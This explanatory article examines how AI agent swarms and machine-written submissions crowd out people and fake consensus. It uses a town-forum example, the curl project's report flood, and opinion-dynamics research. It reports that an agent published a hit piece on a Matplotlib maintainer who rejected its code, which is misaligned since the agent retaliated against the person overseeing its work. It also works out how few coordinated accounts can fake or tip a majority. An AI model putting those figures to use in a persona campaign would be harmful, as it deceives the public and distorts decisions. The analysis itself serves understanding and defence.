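# How large numbers of AI agents can drown out people and fake agreement online

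## What does it mean for AI agents to swamp people online?

AI agents swamp people online when AI-run accounts take up so much of a discussion, vote or public consultation that people go unheard or can no longer tell what others think. An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that takes actions, such as posting a comment or filing a form, with little human direction. The person or organisation that runs a set of agents or accounts is called their operator, and one operator can run thousands.

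In an invented example, a town forum has 1,000 members. On an ordinary day, 100 of them post one comment each, and a typical reader gets through 22 comments. If the forum shows comments in random order, each comment has a 22% chance of reaching that reader. Then one operator adds 200 agents that each post five comments a day. The agents hold a sixth of the accounts but write 1,000 of the day's 1,100 comments. The reader still gets through 22 comments, but only about two are by people. A member's chance of reaching that reader has fallen to 2%, although nobody has deleted a comment or barred a member. This is crowding out, the loss of attention or replies that people suffer when machine contributions fill a channel of limited capacity.

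Now the forum polls its members on closing the high street to cars, which 70% of them oppose. Only 100 members vote, 30 for and 70 against, but all 200 agents vote for it. The page shows 230 votes to 70, so a proposal that most members oppose appears to have 77% support, and a councillor who sees the result will misjudge the town's opinion. This is a false consensus, an appearance of broad, independent agreement produced by accounts under common control. The agents swung the poll largely because most members didn't vote. If all 1,000 members had voted, the agents' side would have lost by 700 votes to 500.

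The last harm develops more slowly, as the operator gains lasting influence before anyone reacts. After three months the agents' accounts are no longer new, members have come to trust some of them, and two have become moderators. By the time volunteers grow suspicious and start checking, the council has already closed the street. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher case that could happen under certain conditions, in which thousands of personas harass a politician or journalist. By the time monitoring teams can tell the campaign from genuine criticism, the target may have left public life.

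Crowding out and fake agreement can occur separately. Agents that only press "like" can fake a majority without displacing any comments, and agents that chatter about recipes can displace many comments without faking agreement. Agents can also join a discussion without crowding people out. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared discussions among people alone with discussions that AI agents joined, and found that the agents made discussions much more responsive and broadened the range of topics that the people themselves raised. That experiment tested whether agents can improve a conversation, whereas an operator who wants a street closed would use them for other purposes.

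### Agents, personas and false identities

Writers define "agent" differently. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act. A chatbot answers questions, whereas an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, count any system based on a language model that has some autonomy and access to tools. Their definition includes ordinary consumer chatbots, since most of these can search the web. This affects how to read their figures, because someone who pastes a chatbot's letter into a government form has used an agent by their definition, even though the person submitted the form.

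A persona is an invented identity that an account presents as a real person, with a name, a photograph and perhaps a job and a home town. Astroturfing is a campaign that an organisation runs but presents as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Both are much older than language models. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes political astroturfing as a campaign in which a centre coordinates participants who pose as independent citizens. The accounts may or may not be automated, and their posts may even be true, but they deceive readers about who is speaking and why. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that use false identities together to mislead people.

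Unlike astroturfing, which works on readers, a Sybil attack exploits how a system counts participants. The attacker creates many identities that the system treats as separate participants, and so gains extra weight. Douceur introduced the term in 2002 in *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on networks of computers that share work without a central manager. Such a network might store copies of a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. If one machine poses as several, it may receive all the copies, and the file is no longer protected. The paper therefore distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, which is all that the others can see.

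If a system can tolerate a share φ of hostile identities, and each hostile entity can present *g* identities, the system can tolerate only a share φ/*g* of hostile entities. For example, if a poll can tolerate 20% dishonest accounts and each dishonest operator holds 200 accounts, it can tolerate only 0.1% dishonest participants. Douceur also proved that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large network meets. The town forum has no such authority, since it gives an account to anyone with an email address.

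### From botnets to swarms

Older networks of automated accounts, or botnets, mostly relied on repetition. They posted the same material often enough for a platform's ranking software to treat it as popular, following rigid scripts and schedules that people set by hand. Campaigns with human staff were often just as repetitive. Schoch and colleagues found that, in campaigns Twitter had exposed, an average of 74% of the accounts in each campaign had posted or reposted the same message as another account within a short time. They attribute this partly to hired workers copying and pasting because employers cannot easily see how much effort they put into a convincing persona. The accounts also posted during office hours.

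A language model removes the reason for copying, because a fresh wording costs next to nothing. Schroeder and colleagues, writing in the journal *Science* in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. The agents keep persistent identities and memory. A forum account that mentioned two children in March still has two children in June.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content. One complains about exhaust fumes and another longs for a café terrace, and both want the street closed.
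3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses. If the terrace draws replies and the fumes do not, more agents take up the terrace.
4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
5. They can deploy across platforms, so the campaign can also turn up in a neighbourhood chat group and under the local newspaper's articles.

Unlike a script, a swarm of AI agents can remember a member it answered last week and change its argument when that member objects. It can do this around the clock, and its accounts look like different people to a reader.

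In October 2026 the same lead author returned to the definition with a largely different group. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) require only that agents have partly persistent identities or roles and "some degree of operational autonomy", and they put more weight on the agents' ability to divide work among themselves. They treat these properties as matters of degree. They don't count a large volume of AI-written political text as a swarm, or a set of accounts that reposts centrally written messages on a fixed schedule. People who use AI to manage many accounts are running an AI-assisted operation, which may never qualify as a swarm.

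Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of AI use in these campaigns. At the first, people use AI to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, many accounts keep distinct personas, but people still largely direct them. At the third, agents respond to engagement, change messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. At the fourth, which the researchers consider speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The researchers found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect mixtures of human staff and AI to come first. In the plain sense, then, an AI swarm is many agents with lasting personas that coordinate towards one goal and adapt to responses. Much of what people call an AI swarm fits one of the lower levels.

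Two hundred scripted accounts could have clicked the same button in the town's poll, so rigging it did not require a swarm. Agents' ability to adapt and remember matters more for winning people's trust, which takes longer, and for staying active long enough to use that trust.

### Three sources of machine volume

Machine activity comes from openly labelled bots as well as deceptive campaigns. These automated accounts do jobs such as posting match results or reminding members of the rules. They tell readers that they are automated, but their posts still take up room on the page. Reddit, a large network of discussion forums, began putting an "[App]" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Developers can register their bots to receive the label. Reddit still removes spam and malicious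 bots, and says it removes around 100,000 accounts a day.

Personal agents, which each serve a real user, are the newest source. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to the company's announcement, as reported by Ortutay, it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Suppose no operator came to the town forum, but 200 of its members each let a personal agent post five comments a day in their name. The agents again write 1,000 comments a day, and members who write their own are about as hard to find as before. But the poll stays accurate as long as each agent casts one vote, as its owner wishes. It may even improve, since members who never bothered to vote now do so through their agents. Schroeder and colleagues allow that personal AI, with clear disclosure and no impersonation, might help people who lack the time or the language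 to take part.

Government offices may already be under this kind of pressure. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. The requests need not be deceptive. They collected 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions, and government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them. Some German social courts, for example, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. In almost every case, a language model wrote the text and a person submitted it by hand. The collection relies on what officials and other credible sources say about the cause, so it cannot establish how much of any surge AI produced.

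Schmitz and colleagues also distinguish between a rise in the number of requests and a rise in the complexity of each. The same distinction applies to the forum. If a member's agent turns two lines into two pages, the member takes up more of other people's reading time without posting more often.

Some cases fall between a campaign and personal use. An advocacy group might give 10,000 supporters an agent that writes to a ministry in each supporter's name. The supporters are real and have agreed to this, but the group chose the argument. The ministry learns from the letters how many people were willing to have their names used, but little about how many reached the view on their own.

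### Why online systems are exposed

Many channels unintentionally relied on effort to limit what people submitted. Narayanan lists 50 examples in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, including letters to elected officials, comments on proposed regulations, product reviews, petitions and academic peer review. When a letter took an evening to write, 100 different letters were fair evidence that 100 people cared. An agent can write that many in minutes, and the office that receives them may still count them the same way.

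It is easy to read each like, reply, sign-in or comment as a separate person with a separate opinion. Large counts are informative mainly when those opinions really are separate. If 200 people guess a quantity independently, and their errors lean in no common direction, the average of their guesses has a typical error about one-fourteenth the size of a single person's (one divided by the square root of 200). But if 200 accounts repeat one person's guess, the average is no more accurate than that guess. Schroeder and colleagues likewise note that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on independent judgements, and they expect citizens to overestimate how much they can learn from an artificial consensus.

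Laboratory evidence suggests that people do neglect independence. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, set out from older work on conformity, which suggests that people may rely too much on apparent agreement even when it is obviously wrong. Across the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it came from a single original source as when it came from several independent ones. Personas make the mistake easier still, because they conceal the common origin. (Psychologists also speak of a "false consensus effect", which is something else: people's tendency to expect that others share their own beliefs.)

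Institutions make the same inference in public. In Washington State, anyone can register online for or against a bill before a hearing. In February 2026, more than 100,000 names were registered against a proposed tax on people earning over $1 million a year, and fewer than 10,000 in favour or as "other", according to the Seattle public radio station KUOW (2026). Opponents of the income tax treated the total as a measure of opinion, as in the Washington Senate Republicans' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*. Supporters alleged that many of the sign-ins were fraudulent. *Income tax battle is fully engaged as Legislature enters home stretch*, a statement against the tax by state senator Wilson, gives a count with duplicates removed that still shows a large majority against. But removing duplicates does not catch a false name that appears only once. Wilson agreed with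 critics that sign-ins are hardly a "bulletproof measure of public opinion", and preferred to put the tax on the ballot.

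## How does a flood of machine contributions push people out?

A clerk can total 100,000 sign-ins in a moment, but someone has to read, check and answer each letter, bug report or proposed piece of software. Agents can now write these with almost no effort, while people still need hours to deal with them.

Reviewing the results of an AI scan can cost far more than producing them. One scan of a company's software covered 1.8 million lines of code, cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible flaws. At half an hour each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, at a cost of $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about nine cents to produce and would cost $36 to review. Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) takes these figures from Contrast Security. The firm sells software-security products, so it has an interest in making raw scans look unmanageable. The half-hour is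 also an assumption, but even at three minutes each, reviewing the findings would cost about 40 times as much as producing them.

Submissions used to take more effort, which limited their number and helped to sort them. Someone who needed a weekend to find and describe a flaw would usually report it only if they believed it was real. Now the recipient has to sort the real flaws from the false ones.

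### When there is more than staff can read

Suppose an office receives 100 items a day, all from people, and its staff can read 100 a day. Then 900 machine-written items a day start to arrive as well. If staff pick items at random, each item has a 10% chance of being read, so only about 10 of the 100 human items get read. The office would need ten times the staff to read everything. In general, if staff can read *R* items a day and receive *H* from people and *M* from machines, they will read about *R* × *H*/(*H* + *M*) human items once the total exceeds *R*.

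Sorting the items before reading them helps only if staff can tell machine items from human ones, and can do it quickly. Staff who can read 100 items a day might receive 1,000, of which 100 come from people. If checking whether an item came from a machine takes a tenth as long as reading it, sorting all 1,000 uses up the whole day. If it takes a hundredth as long, sorting uses a tenth of the day, and staff can still read 90 of the 100 human items.

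A simpler response is to read items from familiar names first. Say 60 of the human items come from regular correspondents and 40 from newcomers. After reading the 60, staff have 40 readings left for 940 items from strangers, and they reach fewer than two of the newcomers' items. They now read about 62 human items a day instead of 10, but a newcomer's chance of being read has fallen from 10% to about 4%. With 90 regulars and 10 newcomers, it would be about 1%. Since every regular was once a newcomer, the office risks eventually running out of regulars.

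### The curl project

The software project curl has documented a flood of this kind in detail. It maintains a free program for transferring data, and its founder, Stenberg, estimates that there are perhaps 30 billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Anyone may report a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and curl used to pay for valid reports through a bug bounty. Stenberg (2025) reported in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that three or four reports arrived each week in September 2025. A team of seven assessed them. Each assessment took from hours to several days and usually occupied more than one team member.

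Many reports in that period were machine-written nonsense. One that Stenberg dissects in his talk named a nonexistent function and described a crash that does not happen. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%, according to a blog post by the company TCG. In January 2026, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, ITPro reported in *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. On 1 February, curl ended the bounty to remove the financial incentive to send junk.

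The junk reports had largely stopped by spring, though better AI models may have contributed to that as much as the end of the payments. The total number of reports kept rising. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI tools arrived. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026).

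These better reports put more strain on the team than the junk had. A maintainer (someone who looks after the code) can close an invented report as soon as they spot the invention, but has to investigate an accurate one fully. Some opponents of AI urged curl to ignore anything made with it. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, answered that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. Better machine contributions can therefore make crowding out worse, because the recipient no longer has a good reason to discard them.

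Curl then closed its channel for vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*, but kept its other channels open. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he writes that maintainers could again review code changes that contributors had queued up and return to parts of the program they had neglected. The pause freed time for work that the reports had crowded out, but it was not a clean experiment. Some maintainers went on holiday, and the number of unanswered issues and code changes rose during the month before returning to normal. The team had feared a backlog of reports after reopening, but none came. Curl received seven in the first week, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 8 August 2026, which suggests that many people who would have sent a report in July did not send it later.

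The relief lasted until October, when about ten reports a day arrived for a week. If each had taken one person a working day, the project would have needed ten people just to handle them. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from 26 October people should report all but the most serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help to assess and fix them. This allows more people to share the work, but it doesn't reduce the work in each report, and it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. In response to a steep rise in AI-assisted code changes, the project also now limits each contributor to two open changes at once, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026.

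Newcomers to curl have not lost out in the way the office example predicts. According to Stenberg's weekly report of 21 November, the project had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Only fourteen of them had made ten or more accepted changes, and five of those were newcomers. Stenberg believes that the public reports give would-be contributors more places to start, but the policy of publishing them was less than four weeks old and cannot explain most of the year's total. He also notes that many of these contributors have help from AI tools. The tools that filled the queue of reports also seem to have made it easier for people to contribute code, which gives Stenberg more to review.

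### An agent and a task meant for beginners

The best-known dispute over agent-written code began in February 2026, when an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The account was responding to a task labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions.

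The label mattered as much as the rule because it set the task aside for newcomers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had spent longer describing and testing the task than he would have needed to do it himself, to give an inexperienced programmer a way into the project. An agent that completes such a task takes a newcomer's place, and the time maintainers spend teaching it is wasted. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

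By then the agent had published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh for the rejection. He estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, and said they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand. Shambaugh's follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The operator's account cannot be verified. If it is true, someone who meant to help and typed a few words a day took up many hours of a volunteer's time.

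Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, stopped posting. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* restricts the use of generative AI. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* rejects AI-generated solutions to "good first issue" tasks and bans using agents to automate contributions. At GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, the team that reviews add-ons now rejects any that appear AI-generated, according to TCG. One GNOME reviewer, who had spent days on more than 15,000 lines of such code, said it made everyone wait longer.

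A proposal at SciPy, a library for scientific computing, would treat newcomers more strictly than regulars. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, Jake suggested that first-time contributors should have to write their code themselves. He worried that this might put off valuable people, and conceded that a rule relying on contributors' own declarations would be imperfect. Someone objected that a careless contribution is as unwelcome from a person on their hundredth as from a first-timer. Judging all contributions by the care put into them would be fairer to newcomers, but maintainers would have to read each one first.

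### Floods without malice

Curl requested its largest single delivery of reports. In late October 2026 the project enrolled in a service from the AI company Anthropic that scans important free software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November one automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, as many as curl received in about three months at its September 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

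Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something real, but mostly to faults that no user had run into. Stenberg passed the reports to his colleagues over several days so that they wouldn't get them all at once. Nearly two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs still needed attention, and he was wondering whether curl should stay in the scheme. Anthropic's service was free, curl had accepted it, and the findings were mostly accurate, but the maintainers still had weeks of work they would not otherwise have chosen.

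Personal agents could add to the strain that some government offices already attribute to AI. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer used it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way, according to internal data cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI launched a paid rival, Dots, on 29 September 2026. Both products can send a request as well as write it, because they can use their users' email, logins and calendars (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

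A hypothetical council complaints desk serves 100,000 households and can read 100 complaints a day. It can keep up if each household complains, on average, no more than once every 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. If AI agents make complaining so easy that each household does it once a year, the desk receives about 274 complaints a day and can read only 36% of them. Every complaint may be justified. Many may even come from people who always had good reason to complain but never had the time, in which case the earlier, lower number of complaints understated the problem. But a complaint that a resident spent an evening writing by hand now has roughly a one-in-three chance of being read. Meanwhile, a neighbour's agent can resend its complaint every week, which takes the neighbour no effort but adds to the desk's work.

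Agents also tend to repeat one another. Stenberg notes that curl receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on the same code. Likewise, if a thousand residents ask similar agents about the same parking rule, they may send the council a thousand versions of one letter, and someone has to open each one to find out that it repeats the others. The same problem applies to comments on proposed regulations and papers submitted to conferences.

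### How much of the internet is automated?

The most quoted figure is for web traffic. Automated programs produced more than 53% of it in 2025, up from 51% in 2024, according to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). Programs that the report classes as "bad bots" account for 40% of all traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. Imperva and its owner, Thales, sell protection against bots, so they benefit if website owners find these numbers alarming. The figures also stop at the end of 2025, months before Muse and Dots existed.

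Traffic is a poor guide to who is posting because it measures how many times browsers and other programs request something from a website, such as a page, an image or a price. A search engine's crawler that fetches 10,000 pages adds a lot of traffic without posting a word, while an agent might need only a few requests to post a comment that 10,000 people read. Machines could therefore generate most traffic and write either a small share of posts or a very large one.

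Counts of text are more relevant to the question, but they depend on guesses about who wrote it. Stenberg says that curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the few months before late October 2026 and that every one involved AI to some extent. He judges mainly by their wording, length and detail, which can't show whether an agent found and filed a flaw alone or a person had a chatbot write up their own discovery. People can also be mistaken for bots. An early Tsinghua University study, cited by Shambaugh, estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

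## How many controlled accounts does it take to fake or shift a majority?

Faking a majority in a simple count takes one account more than the real margin, unless the voting rules take fake voters into account. In the town forum's poll, where 30 members voted to close the street and 70 voted against, 41 accounts would have been enough. If all 1,000 members had voted and split the same way, the operator would have needed 401. The number of accounts needed to change what members think or dare to say is much harder to estimate. Estimates range from a few per cent of participants to about a quarter, largely because researchers make different assumptions about how people respond to one another.

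### How much a crowd's agreement is worth

When people's opinions are not independent, statisticians express what their agreement is worth as an effective sample size, the number of fully independent people whose average would be as reliable as the average of the actual crowd. Suppose there are *n* voices, and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then:

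effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula follows from how errors cancel. If each voice has an error with variance σ², the average of *n* independent voices has a variance of σ²/*n*, because some people guess too high and others too low. Errors with a correlation of *r* tend to point the same way, which multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. With 1,000 voices and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 100.9, so the crowd's average is about as accurate as that of 10 independent people. At that correlation, even a million voices are worth no more than 10 independent people.

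A correlation of 0.1 can arise without deception, because people who watch the same broadcast or ask the same chatbot will share some errors. An operator can push it much higher. Suppose 100 forum members independently estimate how many cars use the high street each day, and 200 agents then all post the same further guess. The average correlation across the 300 estimates is 0.44, and the effective sample size falls from 100 to just over 2. Someone who knew which accounts belonged to the operator could count their guesses as one estimate, which would bring the effective sample size to 101. Most readers cannot know this, and *The Illusion of Consensus* suggests that many would not adjust for the repetition even if they did.

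The calculation is also generous to the operator because it treats the repeated figure as an honest guess. An operator who wants the street closed will pick a figure that supports closing it, and collecting more copies of that figure won't correct the bias.

### How a few votes or accounts can look like many

An operator may need fewer accounts than it takes to win a vote if a few early votes attract real ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested this on a news-discussion site for five months. They randomly gave some new comments a single up-vote or down-vote and left others alone, so comment quality could not explain any later difference. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Down-votes also attracted more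 down-votes, but other readers gave enough extra up-votes to cancel them out.

False up-votes led to further up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the false votes led more people to vote but didn't seem to attract more favourable voters. He concludes that at least part of the effect came from people changing their judgement of a comment.

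That site listed comments by date, so an up-vote did not make a comment easier to find. On Reddit, a post's score helps determine its position. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program that randomly voted on new Reddit posts between September 2013 and January 2014. Across 93,019 posts, one up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average, not counting the added vote. It also made a post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. Glenski and Weninger attribute this largely to visibility, since more people see a post with a higher score, and most people who vote will vote up.

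For comments on Reddit, by contrast, an extra up-vote made no significant difference to the average final score, while a down-vote cut it by 37%. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that in a long discussion one early down-vote can be enough to push a comment out of sight. An operator on such a site might therefore gain more by down-voting opponents' comments than by up-voting its own.

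Both experiments measured votes on posts and comments, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind about the underlying issue. They also added only one vote at a time. A hundred coordinated votes might have a much larger effect, or might look so suspicious that they have none. Most of the Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less, so three or four accounts could outweigh everyone else on a typical post.

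Accounts can also seem more numerous than they are because of who follows them. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) illustrates this with a network of 14 people, three of whom hold some opinion. If those three have enough connections, each of the other 11 sees the opinion among at least half of their own contacts. In a second version of the same network, three different people hold the opinion, and nobody sees it among that many of their contacts. This "majority illusion" arises because a person with many contacts affects many other people's impression of what is normal.

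In simulated networks of 10,000 members, with a few highly connected members and many poorly connected ones, an opinion held by 5% could look like the majority view to 60–80% of members. This happened only when the best-connected members held the opinion, and the effect was strongest when poorly connected members mostly followed well-connected ones. If the 5% were instead chosen at random, someone following ten accounts would have about a three-in-a-million chance of seeing a majority for the opinion.

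Real networks gave smaller effects. When Lerman and colleagues assigned an opinion to 20% of the members of a network of linked political blogs, it could look like the majority view to 60–70% of the blogs. The effect was weaker in a network of physicists who had written papers together. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) describes a 34-member karate club in which eight members could make it seem to 24 others that at least half their friends held an unpopular belief. *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) points out that in some networks it is impossible for most members to be wrong about the majority view.

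This makes 200 new accounts with no followers much less useful to an operator than a handful that everyone reads. In the town forum, the two agents that became moderators might do more than the other 198 to make closing the street look popular. But poorly connected bots may still succeed in spreading falsehoods. Keijzer and Mäs found this in *The strength of weak bots*, using a model they built to explain why material from bots often spreads quickly even though bots reach few people directly.

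### When everyone copies someone else

What people see can eventually change what they think. The voter model is one of the simplest mathematical descriptions of how this might happen. Everyone holds one of two opinions, and from time to time each person copies the opinion of someone else chosen at random. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) adds participants who closely resemble an operator's accounts, because they never change their own opinion but others can copy it.

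Suppose *A* immovable accounts want the street closed and *B* want it open, alongside *S* ordinary members. Let *x* be the share of ordinary members who favour closing it. An opponent becomes a supporter by copying any supporter, ordinary or immovable, which happens at a rate proportional to (1 − *x*)(*Sx* + *A*). A supporter becomes an opponent at a rate proportional to *x*(*S*(1 − *x*) + *B*). Support stops drifting when the two rates are equal:

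(1 − *x*)(*Sx* + *A*) = *x*(*S*(1 − *x*) + *B*)

The term *Sx*(1 − *x*) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *x* = *A*/(*A* + *B*). With 40 immovable accounts for closing the street and 10 against, support averages 80% in the long run, whether the town has a thousand ordinary members or a million. When two ordinary members disagree, each is as likely to copy the other, so their influence balances out and only the immovable accounts push support steadily toward one side.

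In a large population with 40 immovable accounts against 10, support would fluctuate around 80%, typically straying about six percentage points to either side. With four against one, the average would still be 80%, but support would typically stray by about 16 points. With one on each side, every split is equally likely.

A larger population also takes longer to shift with the same number of immovable participants. If 50 of 1,000 participants are immovable, support covers half the distance to its long-run average in about 14 rounds, where a round gives each participant one chance, on average, to copy someone. If 50 of a million are immovable, it takes about 14,000 rounds, or 38 years at one round a day. A small group of accounts can therefore dominate the long-run average in a huge population but shift support very little before the decision about closing the street is made.

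The model also implies that a single account that never changes its opinion will eventually convert everyone, provided no equally immovable account opposes it. Real people are harder to move than that. They have their own information, such as whether they drive to the shops, and they trust some people more than others. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people state an opinion, see someone else's and then answer again. In one of these, people most often kept their original opinion. Compromising was the next most common response, followed by copying the other person outright.

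In Friedkin and Johnsen's version of the model, people's starting views keep influencing them, which limits how far agents can shift opinion. Suppose the forum's 1,000 members begin with an average support of 30%, and each gives equal weight to their own starting view and to the average view of everyone on the forum. If 200 agents then constantly argue for closing the street, average support among members rises to 40%. The operator would need 667 agents to raise it to 50%, and no number of agents could raise it above 65%. If members ignored their starting views and followed only the average, the same 200 agents would eventually bring support to 100%.

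In some experiments, each additional person who voices an opinion adds less influence than the one before, while in others a large majority has more than its proportional share. Starnini and colleagues report that these results conflict partly because some experiments use people with no strong prior view and others use people who already have one. If each additional voice adds less, no number of participants on one side who never change their opinion can produce unanimity in the voter model. Starnini and colleagues also note Solomon Asch's finding from the 1950s that a single dissenter can greatly weaken a majority's influence on someone. A false consensus may therefore be fragile if even one real opponent remains visible.

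The voter model has some support from real data. A version of it reproduces how vote shares varied between counties in US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. But other processes could produce the same pattern, so the match does not show that voters copy one another at random.

In the town example, the number of agents needed rises with the number of members who would never accept the closure. Under pure copying, bringing average support to 80% would take 40 agents if there were ten such members and 400 if there were 100. An operator who counts only the undecided members will badly underestimate how many accounts it needs.

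### How large must a committed minority be?

Other models start with nearly everyone in agreement, then add a committed minority who never change position while others adapt to them. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) found that such a minority can quickly convert everyone else once it exceeds about 10% of the population.

In their model, a person can hold opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of their opinions to a random listener. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, they add it. If they already hold it, both people drop the other opinion. Someone who believes only B therefore usually has to hear A twice before giving up B, and hearing B in between can send them back to believing only B. When A has few committed supporters, most people who come to hold both opinions soon hear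 B again.

When the minority exceeds 10% of the population, enough waverers meet A a second time to start a chain reaction, and doubling the population adds only a fixed amount to the time needed for a takeover. Below 10%, the minority would still win eventually in any finite population, but doubling the population roughly squares the waiting time, so a takeover would effectively never happen in a large community.

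The 10% figure comes from a model in which committed members talk no more than anyone else. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), Mistry, Zhang and colleagues simulated people with different tendencies to communicate, and found that a minority of especially active communicators could succeed at about a tenth of the size. This seems closer to the situation of an operator with a swarm, since AI agents can post all day. But partisan divisions in the simulated population made the existing consensus harder to overturn, so a swarm would have more difficulty on the subjects that political operators care about.

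In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 194 people, whom they recruited online and placed in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of participants saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's answers, and did not know how large the group was. Each group soon settled on one name.

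The researchers then introduced people who stuck to one new name. Five groups had a committed minority of less than 25%, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25–31%, and in each, most of the other participants switched. In one pair of groups, one minority failed and the other, with just one more person, succeeded. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group.

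Memory helps explain why the threshold was higher than 10%. Centola and colleagues assume that people use recent rounds to choose the name most likely to match their next partner's. They found that participants behaved as if they remembered about 12 rounds. If 10% of a group uses a new name, the chance that someone meets it in most of their last 12 rounds is about one in 20,000. At 25%, the chance is about one in 70. The few people who meet it that often switch to it, which makes it more common for everyone else. In Xie and colleagues' model, people switch after far fewer encounters, so a smaller minority is enough.

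The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist among people, but a name for a face is an unusual kind of opinion. Nobody cared which name was used, and everybody lost money by holding out. Residents who oppose closing a street, by contrast, gain nothing by agreeing with a stranger who wants it closed. The researchers say that 25% is not a universal value, and that emotional attachment to an existing practice could add resistance. But in their model, a moderate bias towards the established choice raises the threshold only slightly.

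A much smaller share may be enough to silence a majority. *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) models the "spiral of silence", a theory that people who believe they are in the minority tend to stop speaking. Their silence makes the other side look larger, which discourages more people from speaking. The model is usually cited for its finding that bots making up 2–4% of a network can be enough to tip the climate of opinion.

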